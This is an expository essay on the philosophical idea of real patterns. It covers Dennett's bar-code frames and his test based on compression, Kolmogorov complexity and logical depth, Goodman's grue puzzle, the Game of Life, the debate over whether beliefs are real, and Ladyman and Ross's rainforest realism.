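# Real patterns: compression and the existence of large-scale structure

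## Fine-grained description, coarse-grained description and compression

In the philosophy of science, a real pattern is a regularity that counts as existing because describing the world in terms of it leaves out a great deal of detail and still supports prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the idea in 1991, in an essay about beliefs, and other philosophers have since applied it to fluids, particles and most other objects of science. The idea addresses a problem about levels of description that arises even for a box of gas.

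Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, introduces the problem with a sealed box of gas, a few centimetres across, that holds about $10^{24}$ atoms. A full description gives three numbers for each atom's position and three for its velocity, or $6 \times 10^{24}$ numbers, and Newton's laws determine how they change over time. At eight bytes per number, the list for a single instant would take up nearly $5 \times 10^{25}$ bytes. But if the gas has settled down, a physicist can also describe it by its pressure, volume and temperature. No single atom has a pressure or a temperature, and neither word appears in the theory of the atoms. The problem is whether the short description describes something that exists in the box or is only a convenient way of talking about atoms.

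Philosophers have three usual answers. According to reduction, the gas and its heat are real, but they are nothing over and above the molecules and their energy. According to instrumentalism, talk of gases is a useful fiction for calculation, and only the lower-level things exist. According to elimination, the large-scale thing does not exist at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* gives the example of phlogiston, which chemists dropped when they adopted the oxygen theory of combustion. Some metaphysicians even deny that dogs exist, and the encyclopedia's *Ordinary Objects* describes their view that there are only partless particles "arranged dogwise".

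Wallace sees problems with the first two views, reduction and instrumentalism. The simplest form of reduction identifies a fluid with the sum of its atoms, but that sum is a set of isolated points in empty space, while the fluid of fluid dynamics is a smooth continuum. In the clearest derivations, the fluid corresponds to a set of long-wavelength components of the atoms' distribution, which is not much like a whole made of parts. Instrumentalism about fluids extends to atoms, because atoms depend on quantum fields, and the best current theory of those fields is itself an approximation to something unknown. A consistent instrumentalist therefore has to treat every entity that science has ever described, including scientists, as a fiction. One can accept this and say that only the unknown bottom level exists, but then the view no longer distinguishes gases from atoms, which was the reason for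 introducing it. An eliminativist who stops at atoms faces the same difficulty.

According to the real-patterns view, whether a large-scale structure exists depends on how well a large-scale description compresses and predicts. The view therefore needs exact definitions of compression and prediction, which come from statistical mechanics and the theory of computation.

### Microstates and macrostates

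A microstate is a complete description of a system at the finest level under discussion. For a gas of $n$ molecules that means $6n$ numbers, even though the molecules have parts of their own. A coarse-graining is a rule that maps many microstates to one less detailed state, the macrostate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) writes $M(x)$ for the macrostate that belongs to microstate $x$ and collects all the microstates that share a macrostate into a region:

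$$X_M = \{x \in X : M(x) = M\}$$

Here $X$ is the set of all microstates the system could be in. Each macrostate corresponds to a region of $X$, and the regions cover $X$ without overlapping, so each microstate has exactly one macrostate. The pressure therefore cannot change while every molecule keeps its position and momentum. But the microstate can change without changing the macrostate, as when two molecules of the same kind are swapped.

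Coarse-grainings are easy to define. For example, one rule sorts microstates by whether the number of molecules in the left half of the box is odd or even. This rule satisfies the definition and reduces $6 \times 10^{24}$ numbers to a single bit. But the bit is a poor basis for a theory, because it flips every time a molecule crosses the midline and its present value is no guide to its value a second later. Pressure and temperature are nearly as brief a description, and their present values do help predict later ones. Carroll and Parola (2024) stress in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* that this is unusual. Throwing away information about the microstate generally makes accurate prediction impossible, so a coarse-graining that keeps its predictive power reflects a special fact about how the small parts behave.

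Even within physics, people disagree about what justifies one coarse-graining over another. In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann defined the equilibrium of a gas by laying a grid over the positions and momenta that one particle can have and counting the particles in each cell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument works only if the grid lines run parallel to the position and momentum axes, and physicists cannot eliminate the grid by letting the cells shrink towards zero. If a macrostate depends on a grid that somebody chose, there is some reason to suspect that it is only bookkeeping.

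### Compression and Kolmogorov complexity

Lossless compression, as in a zip file, allows exact recovery of the original, while lossy compression, as in most digital photographs, permanently discards some detail. Coarse-graining is lossy, since nobody can recover the positions of the molecules from the temperature. The basic theory of compression by computer programs, however, deals with lossless compression.

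Its central quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, defines it as

$$C_U(x) = \min\{|y| : U(y) = x\}$$

where $U$ is a decompressor (in effect, a programming language) and $|y|$ is the length of the description $y$ in bits. The definition involves no method for finding $y$ and no limit on how long $U$ may run. A string of one million repetitions of "01" is two million bits long, but a program for it needs only an instruction to repeat and the number one million, which takes 20 bits.

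Most strings have no such short description, which can be proved by counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but only $2^{n-c} - 1$ descriptions with fewer than $n - c$ bits, and each description yields at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^c$ has a description more than $c$ bits shorter than itself. For $c = 7$ that is under 1 per cent. Shen asks the reader to imagine a company whose software compresses every sufficiently long file to at most 90 per cent of its size. Such software is impossible, since fewer than one in $2^{99{,}999}$ files of a million bits could be compressed that much. Compressible data are very rare among all possible data, so finding some is evidence about where they came from.

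The exact value of the complexity depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. Suppose that a rival language $V$ allows shorter descriptions. Write an interpreter for $V$ in the original language, and call its length $|v|$. With the interpreter in front, any description in $V$ becomes a description in the original language, so

$$C_U(x) \leq C_V(x) + |v|$$

for every string $x$. The penalty $|v|$ is the same for a string of ten bits and a string of ten billion. For long strings it hardly matters. For short ones it can swamp everything else, because, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out, the theorem puts no limit on its size. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, takes up an extreme case, a computer whose operating system prints the whole human genome whenever someone presses "H".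 Complexities on that machine would still differ from those on a simple one by no more than a constant, but the constant would be the information content of the human genome.

A second, more severe limit is that no program can compute the complexity of an arbitrary string. If one could, another program could take a number $m$, go through the strings one by one, and print the first whose complexity exceeds $m$. This program has a fixed length apart from the digits of $m$, which take only about $\log_2 m$ bits. For large $m$, the program would therefore be far shorter than $m$ bits, yet it would describe a string whose shortest description is longer than $m$ bits. The argument formalizes the Berry paradox, in which a twelve-word phrase defines the smallest number that no twelve-word phrase can define.

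A computer can still approach the value from above by running all the short candidate programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest one that has produced the string so far. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when. A short program proves that a string has a pattern, but proving that a string has none is usually impossible. Shen gives the example of a million coin tosses. Their complexity almost certainly exceeds 100,000 bits, but on a rough estimate, neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove that it does.

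Once we fix a finite precision for positions and velocities, we can write the microstate of the box of gas as a very long string. Bennett observes that when a collection of such strings has a concise description, the average complexity of its members is very close to the collection's ordinary statistical entropy. So even after a physicist has written down the pressure, volume and temperature, specifying a typical microstate takes roughly as many more bits as the gas has entropy, which is an enormous number. The three quantities are therefore not a lossless compression of the microstate. If they count as real because they compress something, it must be something else, such as a record of the gas's large-scale behaviour. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* covers two theories of lossy description, one based on Claude Shannon's statistical theory of communication and the other on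 Andrei Kolmogorov's work on programs.

### Logical depth

A string can have high Kolmogorov complexity without being complex in the everyday sense. A sequence of coin tosses has about as much as a string can have, so Bennett regards Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of randomness. To measure organisation, he proposes logical depth, the time a near-shortest program takes to produce the string. The idea rests on Occam's razor. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) explains that if someone finds a complicated pattern of unknown origin, it is reasonable to assume that a program close to the shortest possible one generated it. The running time of that program is then an estimate of how much computation went into producing the string.

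Three strings of a million digits show how the two measures come apart.

| String | Near-shortest program | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | A loop that prints "0" | Very low | Shallow |
| Random digits | A print command followed by the digits themselves | Close to the maximum | Shallow |
| The second million digits of pi | Compute pi, discard the first million digits, print the next million | Very low | Possibly deep, but unproven |

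The random string is complex, but it is shallow because printing it takes about as long as reading it in. The digits of pi look just as random. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, point out that if pi is normal, as mathematicians conjecture, its digits all occur equally often, so a compressor that exploits uneven frequencies would save nothing on the first $10^{10}$ of them. A sender who transmits a formula for pi needs only one line, but the receiver then has to compute the digits. Whether this makes the string deep is open, because nobody has ruled out a small program that prints the same digits quickly. Any depth would also be fairly modest, since the digits of pi are computable in polynomial time, as *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) notes. This means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits.

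The definition of depth uses near-shortest programs because the shortest program might be extremely slow when one a few bits longer is fast. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, define a string's depth with an allowance of $b$ bits as the shortest running time among programs for the string that are compressible by at most $b$ bits. They construct a sequence of strings for which raising $b$ by a single bit, from a certain value, lowers the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function, so a figure for depth means little without the value of $b$.

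A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. In Bennett's account, an old rock may well be shallow, since a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly. *Algorithmic statistics* quotes a passage that lists a gas, a perfect crystal and a random sequence as intuitively trivial objects, and contrasts them with the human body and the digits of pi. A short description of a deep object saves memory but takes a long time to unpack, which would matter a good deal to anyone except an imagined all-knowing predictor.

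### Projectibility

Complexity and depth both concern data already collected. A description can compress a record well and then fail to fit the next entry. A regularity is projectible if it holds beyond the data used to find it, and so supports prediction.

A one-line rule about the planets shows that a description can compress the known data without being projectible. In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Daniel Titius took the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, added 4 to each and divided by 10. According to the University of Oregon's *Bode-Titus Law*, six of the first seven results were close to the distances from the Sun of the six planets then known, in units of the Earth's distance. The errors were about 5 per cent or less, according to the figures in the University of Oregon's *Titius-Bode Relation*. The rule then passed two tests on new data. The remaining result, 2.8, matched the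 asteroid belt, and Uranus was found at 19.2, where the rule gives 19.6. But the rule failed for Neptune, which is at 30.1, where the rule gives 38.8.

A puzzle devised by the philosopher Nelson Goodman makes it hard to maintain that the shortest description of the data is always the one that will continue to hold. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", though the two hypotheses disagree about any emerald first examined after the date. "Grue" seems more contrived because its definition mentions a date. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to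 mention the date to define "green". In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the difference in length between the two hypotheses is absorbed into the constant that depends on the language.

Goodman's own solution was that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not because people have used "green" in many more past predictions. This makes projectibility depend on the history of a language. That suited Goodman, who thought that there is no single world independent of the ways people describe it, but it is harder to accept for anyone who believes that gases existed before language did.

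## Dennett's test for a real pattern

Under Dennett's test, a pattern can exist in data before anyone has a word for it, because the test does not depend on the history of any language. Dennett devised the test in *Real Patterns* (1991) to answer the question of whether beliefs exist. People routinely predict one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology. Most philosophers assumed that beliefs either exist or do not. Dennett wanted a milder kind of realism, and had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity.

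Peter Smith objected to the comparison because he thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, since the Earth and the Moon do not really attract each other as two points. Fred Dretske objected that centres of gravity are perfectly real. Dennett replied with the example of his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as precisely defined as a centre of gravity, but no science has any use for it. In his view, centres of gravity are real because they are good abstractions, which help to represent forces. With his test, he tries to explain what makes an abstraction good for some very simple data.

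### The bar-code frames

Dennett's data are six small pictures, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A computer program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black. This produces five black squares, a pattern Dennett calls bar code, but the program also gave some dots the wrong colour at random. The reprint of the paper in Bedau and Humphreys's *Emergence* (2008) gives noise ratios of 25 per cent for frame A, 10 for B, 25 for C, 1 for D, 33 for E and 50 for F. The squares are obvious in frame D, while frame F looks like static.

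The simplest way to send a frame is to list the colour of each dot in order. This list is the bit map, and it takes 900 bits for any frame. By Dennett's test, a pattern exists in the data if some description takes fewer bits than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one with no description appreciably shorter than itself. In the terms of the previous section, a frame has a pattern if its Kolmogorov complexity is clearly below 900 bits.

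For frame D, Dennett suggests a description of the form "bar code, except for dots 57, 88" and so on. One per cent of 900 dots is nine, and it takes 10 bits to pick out one dot among 900, so this list of exceptions costs 90 bits. The same method fails for frame B, where ninety exceptions at 10 bits each cost as much as the bit map. But there is a better method. The sender and the receiver can agree in advance on a numbering of all the possible sets of $k$ wrong dots, and the sender then transmits only the number of the right set. This costs

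$$\log_2 \binom{900}{k}$$

bits, where the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose $k$ dots out of 900. If the noise ratio is the share of dots with the wrong colour, the costs are as follows.

| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list them one by one | Bits to send them as a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | about 70 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | about 420 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | about 725 |
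| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | about 820 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | about 895 |

The sender also has to state how many dots are wrong, which takes 10 bits, and describe bar code itself, which might take a few dozen more. Frames A to D still need comfortably fewer bits than the bit map. Frame E also needs fewer if bar code can be described in about 70 bits. For frame F, the exceptions and their number already take 905 bits, so mentioning bar code saves nothing.

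A frame can therefore contain more or less of a pattern, and ordinary compression software shows the same gradation. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse made six images with increasing noise, each 65 KB uncompressed. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* gives their compressed sizes as 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

Dennett requires a description to belong to a general system, one that could transmit any frame of 900 dots. This rules out counting the letter "F" as a short description of a frame. Naming all $2^{900}$ frames would take up to 900 bits per name, for the same reason that no software can compress every file. A receiver with a codebook of six pictures can identify one from a single letter, but only because somebody sent the pictures earlier.

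The program that made frame F printed bar code before adding the noise. Dennett resists saying that the pattern is still there but invisible, because he thinks a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognise, which makes the phrase "indiscernible pattern" close to a contradiction. However, his noise came from a pseudo-random number generator, a short routine whose output looks random, and he mentions in a footnote that anyone who has the routine can regenerate the whole series. A large enough picture of the same kind would therefore have a very short description: print bar code, then change the dots that the routine picks out. On a literal reading of the test, bar code would then be part of a real pattern, even though nobody could see it in the picture.

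Under Dennett's test, a pattern can be real even if nobody is able to find the shorter description. He includes this proviso because observers differ so much in what they notice. Expert chess players can reproduce a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse with the same pieces in random positions. Novices find both boards equally hard to remember. The order in the real position is there whether or not anyone looking at the board can recognize it.

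A small example by Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, makes the same point, perhaps by accident. Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, he uses a more practical measure, the length of a model plus the length of the corrections that it needs:

$$\mathrm{TDL}(M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

Here $M$ is the model and $D$ the data. Gładziejewski applies it to the string 0110111001101110, ignoring the bits needed for the instruction to repeat and counting one bit for each error. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits for the model and 10 for errors, or 12 in all. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 and 2, or 10, and quoting the string takes 16. He prefers the 10-bit description. But the string is exactly "01101110" written twice, a description he does not list, which takes 8 bits and needs no corrections.

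### Jones and Brown

So far the aim has been an exact copy, but people often don't need one. Someone who cares how much noise there is, but not where it falls, can treat frames A and C as the same pattern, bar code with 25 per cent noise. Someone else may ignore the noise. A frame is also only a sample from a larger supply of data, so people can use a pattern to bet on what comes next.

Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who find different patterns in the same series. Jones uses bar code and expects as many errors as in frame E. Brown sees some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a much more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown tells Jones that the bar code pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies, "If it were an illusion, I'd be broke," and points to his winnings.

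Jones could be right that he will make more money than Brown. At even odds, a bettor who is wrong 33 per cent of the time gains an average of 34 cents per dollar staked, and one who is wrong 5 per cent of the time gains 90 cents. If Brown's calculations take so long that Jones can place three bets for each of his, Jones earns $1.02 while Brown earns 90 cents. Brown still knows everything Jones knows about the series, and more. The story shows that the cruder pattern is not an illusion and can be the better one to use, but it doesn't show that the two gamblers disagree about the facts.

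Dennett finds the same trade-off throughout nature and science. An insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, whereas an anteater works through an area where ants are plentiful. Engineers use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's because the errors are small and the calculations are much easier. According to Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics*, others had studied predictors that tolerate error, but Dennett was apparently the first to put them at the centre of an account of what patterns are.

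The bets also involve prediction, which is not part of Dennett's statement of the test. A description can be short and still fail on new data, as the Titius-Bode rule failed for Neptune. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, reads Dennett as using two criteria, economy of description and projectibility. This fits Dennett's argument, since Jones and Brown can get rich only if their patterns hold for data they have not yet seen.

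### The Game of Life

Dennett moves from patterns of dots to beliefs by using the Game of Life, a simulated world that the mathematician John Horton Conway devised. It is a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Time advances in ticks, and a single rule determines everything that happens. At the next tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on is on, and every other cell is off.

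Three cells in a row are on, and all other cells nearby are off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The end cells have only one each, so they go off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they come on. The row has turned into a column, and at the next tick it turns back into a row.

Five cells in the right arrangement form a glider. After four ticks, it returns to its original shape, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who recognises a glider heading southeast can therefore predict that it will be 1,000 cells further along in 4,000 ticks. To get the same answer from the rule, one has to apply it to the 25 or so cells in and around the glider at every tick, about 100,000 times in all.

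The quick prediction holds provided nothing encroaches on the glider. Stray cells in its path may break it up, and another configuration, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and return to its own original shape. The rule for cells has no exceptions, so all the uncertainty comes from describing the grid in terms of gliders and eaters. In exchange for that uncertainty, the observer gets a different set of objects. A glider travels across the grid, though cells never move, and it remains the same glider even as the cells that make it up change. Dennett asks whether anything really moves, since flashing dots on a screen are the textbook case of apparent motion. One possible answer is that only patterns move, and he then asks whether those moving patterns are at least real.

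His largest example is a chess player. In principle, the grid can hold a universal Turing machine, a general-purpose computer, with streams of gliders as its tape. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version would cover about $10^{13}$ cells, which would need a screen 3 kilometres across at one millimetre per cell. Such a machine could run any chess program, so Dennett supposes that it is running one that plays against itself. There are three ways to predict what the machine will do.

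- An observer can apply the rule cell by cell. This never fails, but it means tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.
- An observer who recognises the Turing machine can work out its next states from its program. This fails if stray debris breaks the machine.
- An observer who recognises a chess player can look for the best move and predict that the gliders which stand for, say, "rook takes queen" will appear. This takes a moment's thought, but it also fails if the program plays badly.

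Dennett calls the "scale of compression" here stupendous, but he goes on to compare the work of prediction rather than the length of two descriptions. A bit map of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid run for 1,000 ticks takes a billion bits. The starting grid and the rule take little more than a million bits and reproduce the run exactly, without any mention of gliders. Gliders pass the test, since describing the run in terms of them is also much shorter than the bit map. But the rule is a strong competitor, and the main advantage of gliders over it is faster prediction. That has more to do with running time, the quantity behind logical depth, than with the program length that the test measures.

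### Ella and the dispute about beliefs

Dennett thinks people are like the chess player in this respect. We take the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. We can easily predict this way that a man will duck if somebody throws a brick at him. Nobody could predict it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

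The comparison with Life is not perfect. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), an exchange about whether linguistic structure is a real pattern, Nefdt and Ladyman point out that the complex patterns in Life come from simple rules. The reply is that beliefs are also a standard example of a real pattern, although what underlies them is notoriously complex. If anything, this strengthens the case for talking about beliefs, because nobody has a rule for neurons as short as the one-line rule that produces gliders.

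Nearly everyone in the debate agreed that folk psychology predicts behaviour well, but they disagreed about why. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are sentences in a language of thought, physically present in the brain. On his view, the pattern in behaviour is a noisy copy of a cleaner pattern inside the head, just as the first frames are noisy copies of the bar code in the program. Dennett answers with a second set of frames, made in nearly the opposite way. The program scattered black dots around five positions along each row, which gave blurred bands. It then picked vertical strips of three dots at random and turned each strip the colour of its majority. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, although no part of the program contained such bars. Beliefs may likewise seem sharp because people report them in words, which are discrete. The second set of frames shows that a sharp pattern in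 data can arise without a sharp original, though it does not show that Fodor was wrong about the brain.

Paul Churchland agreed with much of this but concluded that beliefs do not exist. He expected neuroscience to discover a pattern so much better than folk psychology that people would abandon talk of beliefs. Dennett concedes that a sufficiently detailed neural description would predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but he expects that description to be far too cumbersome to replace folk psychology. Richard Rorty, on Dennett's reading, held that the pattern exists only in the minds of those who see it. Dennett points out that astrologers also see an elaborate system of patterns, but that people have got rich from astrology only by selling it, not by betting on its predictions.

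Donald Davidson's view was closest to Dennett's. Both accepted W. V. Quine's thesis that two manuals for translating a language can both be acceptable, with no fact to decide between them. Davidson thought this harmless. In his view, two interpretations of a person's mind would differ only as the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales do, and nobody doubts that temperature is real because it has two scales. Dennett thinks that two good interpretations of a person can lead to different predictions, whereas switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes a prediction about whether a pond will freeze.

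In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Suppose they each make 1,000 predictions. In 850 cases they agree and are right, and in 50 they agree and are wrong. In the remaining 100 they disagree, and each is right half the time, so each has 900 successes. In one of these disagreements, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones predicts that she will not, and she does. Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. If nothing about the 100 cases indicates in advance who will be right, neither can use the other's successes to improve his own predictions. Dennett concludes that there are two equally real patterns, and that no deeper fact makes one of them a description of Ella's real beliefs.

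Dennett accepts that the last seconds before the act would favour Brown, but says that such evidence lies below the level of beliefs, in details that both men had chosen to treat as noise. He also denies that every interpretation is acceptable. If someone can save his account of Ella only by supposing that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, the account is bad.

The example is weaker than it seems because Brown and Jones are not the only possible forecasters. A third person could study both accounts and give even odds whenever they conflict, so she would never be confidently wrong in those 100 cases. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points to a more general result. When data come from a statistical process, rather than a single record, there is a smallest model that predicts as well as any model based on the data could. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that this model is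 essentially unique. The review leaves open what this means for Dennett. If the result applies to Ella, then Brown and Jones are both approximating a single best model. Dennett could reply that the model may be too large to use, and that it need not mention beliefs at all. There would then still be no single answer to what Ella believes, even with one best forecast of what she will do.

### Realism or instrumentalism

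Dennett ends the paper by refusing to say whether his view is a form of realism or of instrumentalism. He thinks the view is clearer than either label. Many readers have disagreed. Bayne (2024), in *The stories of Daniel Dennett*, reports the charge that Dennett's "mild realism" was realism in name only and that beliefs remained useful fictions. According to Danny Reviews' *Dennett Philosophy*, Christopher Viger found a mix of instrumentalism and modest realism in the intentional stance.

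Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, admitted that the phrase "mild realism" had been at least a tactical mistake. He also regretted having once let people call him an instrumentalist, because traditional instrumentalism gives electrons and mountains the same status as the Equator. But he offered no new label, and wrote that he would explain the ontological status of beliefs once philosophers had agreed about smiles, voices and centres of gravity. This is partly an evasion, since the people who asked wanted to know about beliefs in particular.

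Fodor and Ernie Lepore had argued that on a view like Dennett's, creatures do not really have beliefs, so beliefs cannot help them survive. Dennett replied that by the same reasoning, if centres of gravity are not real things, a low centre of gravity cannot help keep a sailboat from capsizing, which is absurd. The 1991 paper gives a related example of a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by come to believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to them affects the crowd far more than changing the colour of the letters. Anyone can test this by experiment, and Dennett holds that to find such a predictive pattern is to find a causal power.

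John Haugeland had a more exact complaint. He noticed that Dennett used "pattern" both for something an observer can recognise and for something that is there regardless of any observer. Dennett replied that the definition of randomness unites the two notions. Any sequence that is not random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, up to and including "the whole universe considered as a potential observer". This makes patterns objective, but it also makes recognition an almost empty requirement. The reply is also hard to reconcile with what Dennett had written about frame F. If the whole universe counts as an observer, hardly any pattern is indiscernible, and even pseudo-random noise contains a pattern.

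In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) considered whether physics could make talk of beliefs redundant. He granted that any prediction made in terms of beliefs could also be made from some unimaginably long list of physical conditions. But such a list also exists for "is a herbivore", and nobody concludes that herbivores are unreal. He gave a similar reply to Robert Nozick's example of Martians who predict people's behaviour from physics alone. He also accepted that the question of what someone believes often has no exact answer, just as the question of whether two kinds of gull are separate species may have none.

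Gładziejewski divides the view into an objective part and a pragmatic part, which seems the fairest way to read it. The number of bits a description saves does not depend on the observer, but the choice among several good descriptions depends on the user's aims and limits. Dennett is therefore a realist about the fact that bar code compresses frame B, but his view does not provide a single correct list of Ella's beliefs. According to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Dennett had planned to respond to each chapter of a new book about the paper but died before he could.

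Others have taken the test in a more realist direction. Wallace's *Everett and Structure* turns it into a criterion for physics. Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (2022) considers the length of the scheme needed to interpret a system, which Dennett left out. To see a chess game in the Life grid, for example, an observer needs a scheme that specifies which groups of cells stand for which moves. With a complicated enough scheme, one could read a chess game into almost anything. Millhouse therefore proposes that a system really instantiates a pattern to the extent that a short program can carry out the interpretation.

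## Rainforest realism: Ladyman and Ross's definition for all of science

Dennett devised his test to settle a question about beliefs. In *Rainforest Realism* (2000), a chapter in a collection on Dennett's work, the philosopher Don Ross extended it to everything that exists. Ross and the philosopher of physics James Ladyman developed the idea in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, with contributions from David Spurrett and John Collier. The book combines two views. Ontic structural realism holds that physics describes a structure of relations rather than a collection of self-sufficient objects. Rainforest realism holds that to exist is to be a real pattern, at whatever scale.

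### From the desert to the rainforest

The name "rainforest realism" is a reply to Quine, who argued in 1948 that "to be is to be the value of a bound variable". On his view, we find out what exists by writing the best overall scientific theory in formal logic and accepting whatever its statements of the form "there is an x such that" require. Quine thought that physical objects and sets were enough, and he liked the resulting "desert landscape". A rainforest realist also accepts gases, species and markets, if they are real patterns. In Mindscape's *James Ladyman on Reality, Metaphysics, and Complexity*, Ladyman sums up rainforest realism as "to be is to be a real pattern".

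In *Patterns All The Way Up*, a chapter of the 2026 book about Dennett's paper, Ladyman objects that almost all of science, including most of physics, deals with things that are not fundamental, so Quine's approach amounts to denying that they exist. The most fundamental physics that scientists accept is also incomplete, so for now Quine's desert would be empty. Applying the approach to all the sciences at once would not save it, because they do not share a single set of objects. In continuum mechanics an iron bar is continuous matter, while in the atomic model it is a lattice of particles, so a single theory that contained both descriptions would contradict itself.

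### The definition

Ladyman and Ross thought that Dennett's test was too generous. Jones and Brown each have a real pattern, and which one to use depends on how much error a gambler will put up with. As McAllister explains, Ladyman and Ross wanted to avoid an explosion in the number of real patterns, and they did not want reality to depend on an observer's tolerance for noise. Their definition, on page 233 of the book, counts a pattern as real if and only if it meets these conditions:

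- **Projectibility.** The pattern is projectible.
- **Economy.** The pattern has a model that carries information about at least one pattern in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map.
- **Non-redundancy.** No physically possible device could project the same information from another real pattern that has less logical depth.

As Suñé and Martínez point out in *Real patterns and indispensability*, Ladyman and Ross use "pattern" on its own for any string of symbols, whether or not the string has any regularity.

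Projection means calculation. The present positions and velocities of the planets project the position of Mars next year, because a computer could calculate it from them. A pattern such as the law of gravity is projectible if it makes such calculations possible for many inputs that nobody has observed yet. If one input were enough, a machine with the single rule "given this input, print that output" would qualify. Suñé and Martínez doubt that requiring many inputs solves the problem, since somebody could combine them all into one long input with one long output. They prefer to require that the program be very short.

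The projectibility condition excludes coincidences. If a fair die comes up six ten times in a row, "ten sixes" is a short and accurate description of the record, but anyone who bets on an eleventh six will usually lose. The condition also excludes things that have only a location. Anyone can pick out a region of space and time by its coordinates, but if nothing about the region supports a prediction, Ladyman and Ross call it a mere pattern. They say the same of the traditional philosophical individual, a thing with an identity apart from its relations to anything else.

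The economy condition excludes descriptions that just list the data, such as the best available description of Dennett's frame F. It refers to a model because people sometimes have no direct access to a pattern, such as one inside the Sun. The model only has to carry some of the information. For example, geneticists study CpG islands, which are stretches of DNA where the letter C is unusually often followed by G. Nobody could reconstruct a genome from a map of its CpG islands, but the map still contains some information about the genome. Requiring complete reconstruction would exclude most of the patterns that scientists study.

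The non-redundancy condition excludes patterns that add no predictions to those other patterns already provide. In an example Ladyman and Ross take from Dennett, one can predict a thermostat's behavior by supposing that it wants the room to be warmer and believes that the room is cold, but a description of the switch and the furnace gives the same predictions without mentioning beliefs or desires. With a chess computer, however, an observer who stops talking about beliefs and aims loses predictive power. A stock example from metaphysics is the "trout-turkey", an object that consists of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. It adds no predictions to those we can already make from trout and turkeys.

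Ladyman and Ross judge whether a pattern is dispensable by what any physically possible device could do, so human limitations do not count. A predictor with unlimited time and memory may not be physically possible, so which patterns it could do without is a separate question. They also require that a real pattern be projectible from a perspective that physics allows something to occupy. No person has to occupy it, which preserves Dennett's idea that a pattern can be real before anyone finds it.

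In the 2026 chapter, Ladyman explains why the definition refers to perspectives. Anyone who uses a theory is part of the universe and cannot include a complete description of themselves in their model. They need a channel for receiving information about the system and internal states to compute with. They also have to treat their own effects on the rest of the world as negligible. A description of the whole universe at every scale is therefore nothing like a scientific theory anyone could develop and test.

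McAllister objects that the reference to physical possibility is circular. The definition is meant to identify which patterns correspond to structures in the world, but to apply it we already need to know from physics what the world is like. This would be a serious problem for someone trying to work out what exists from raw data alone. Ladyman and Ross instead start from current science and ask what it commits us to, so their verdicts can change whenever physics does.

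### Whether logical depth is the right measure

The economy condition compares the logical depth of an encoding with that of a bit map. Logical depth measures running time, and a bit map is quick to print, so it is not obvious how a better description could have a lower logical depth.

Suppose the depth of an encoding is the time it takes to turn the encoding back into the data. Then even a string of a million zeros fails the condition, because printing it takes about a million steps, whether from a bit map or from a program that repeats "0" a million times. No encoding that reproduces all the data can be decoded much faster than the bit map, so the condition would exclude nearly everything.

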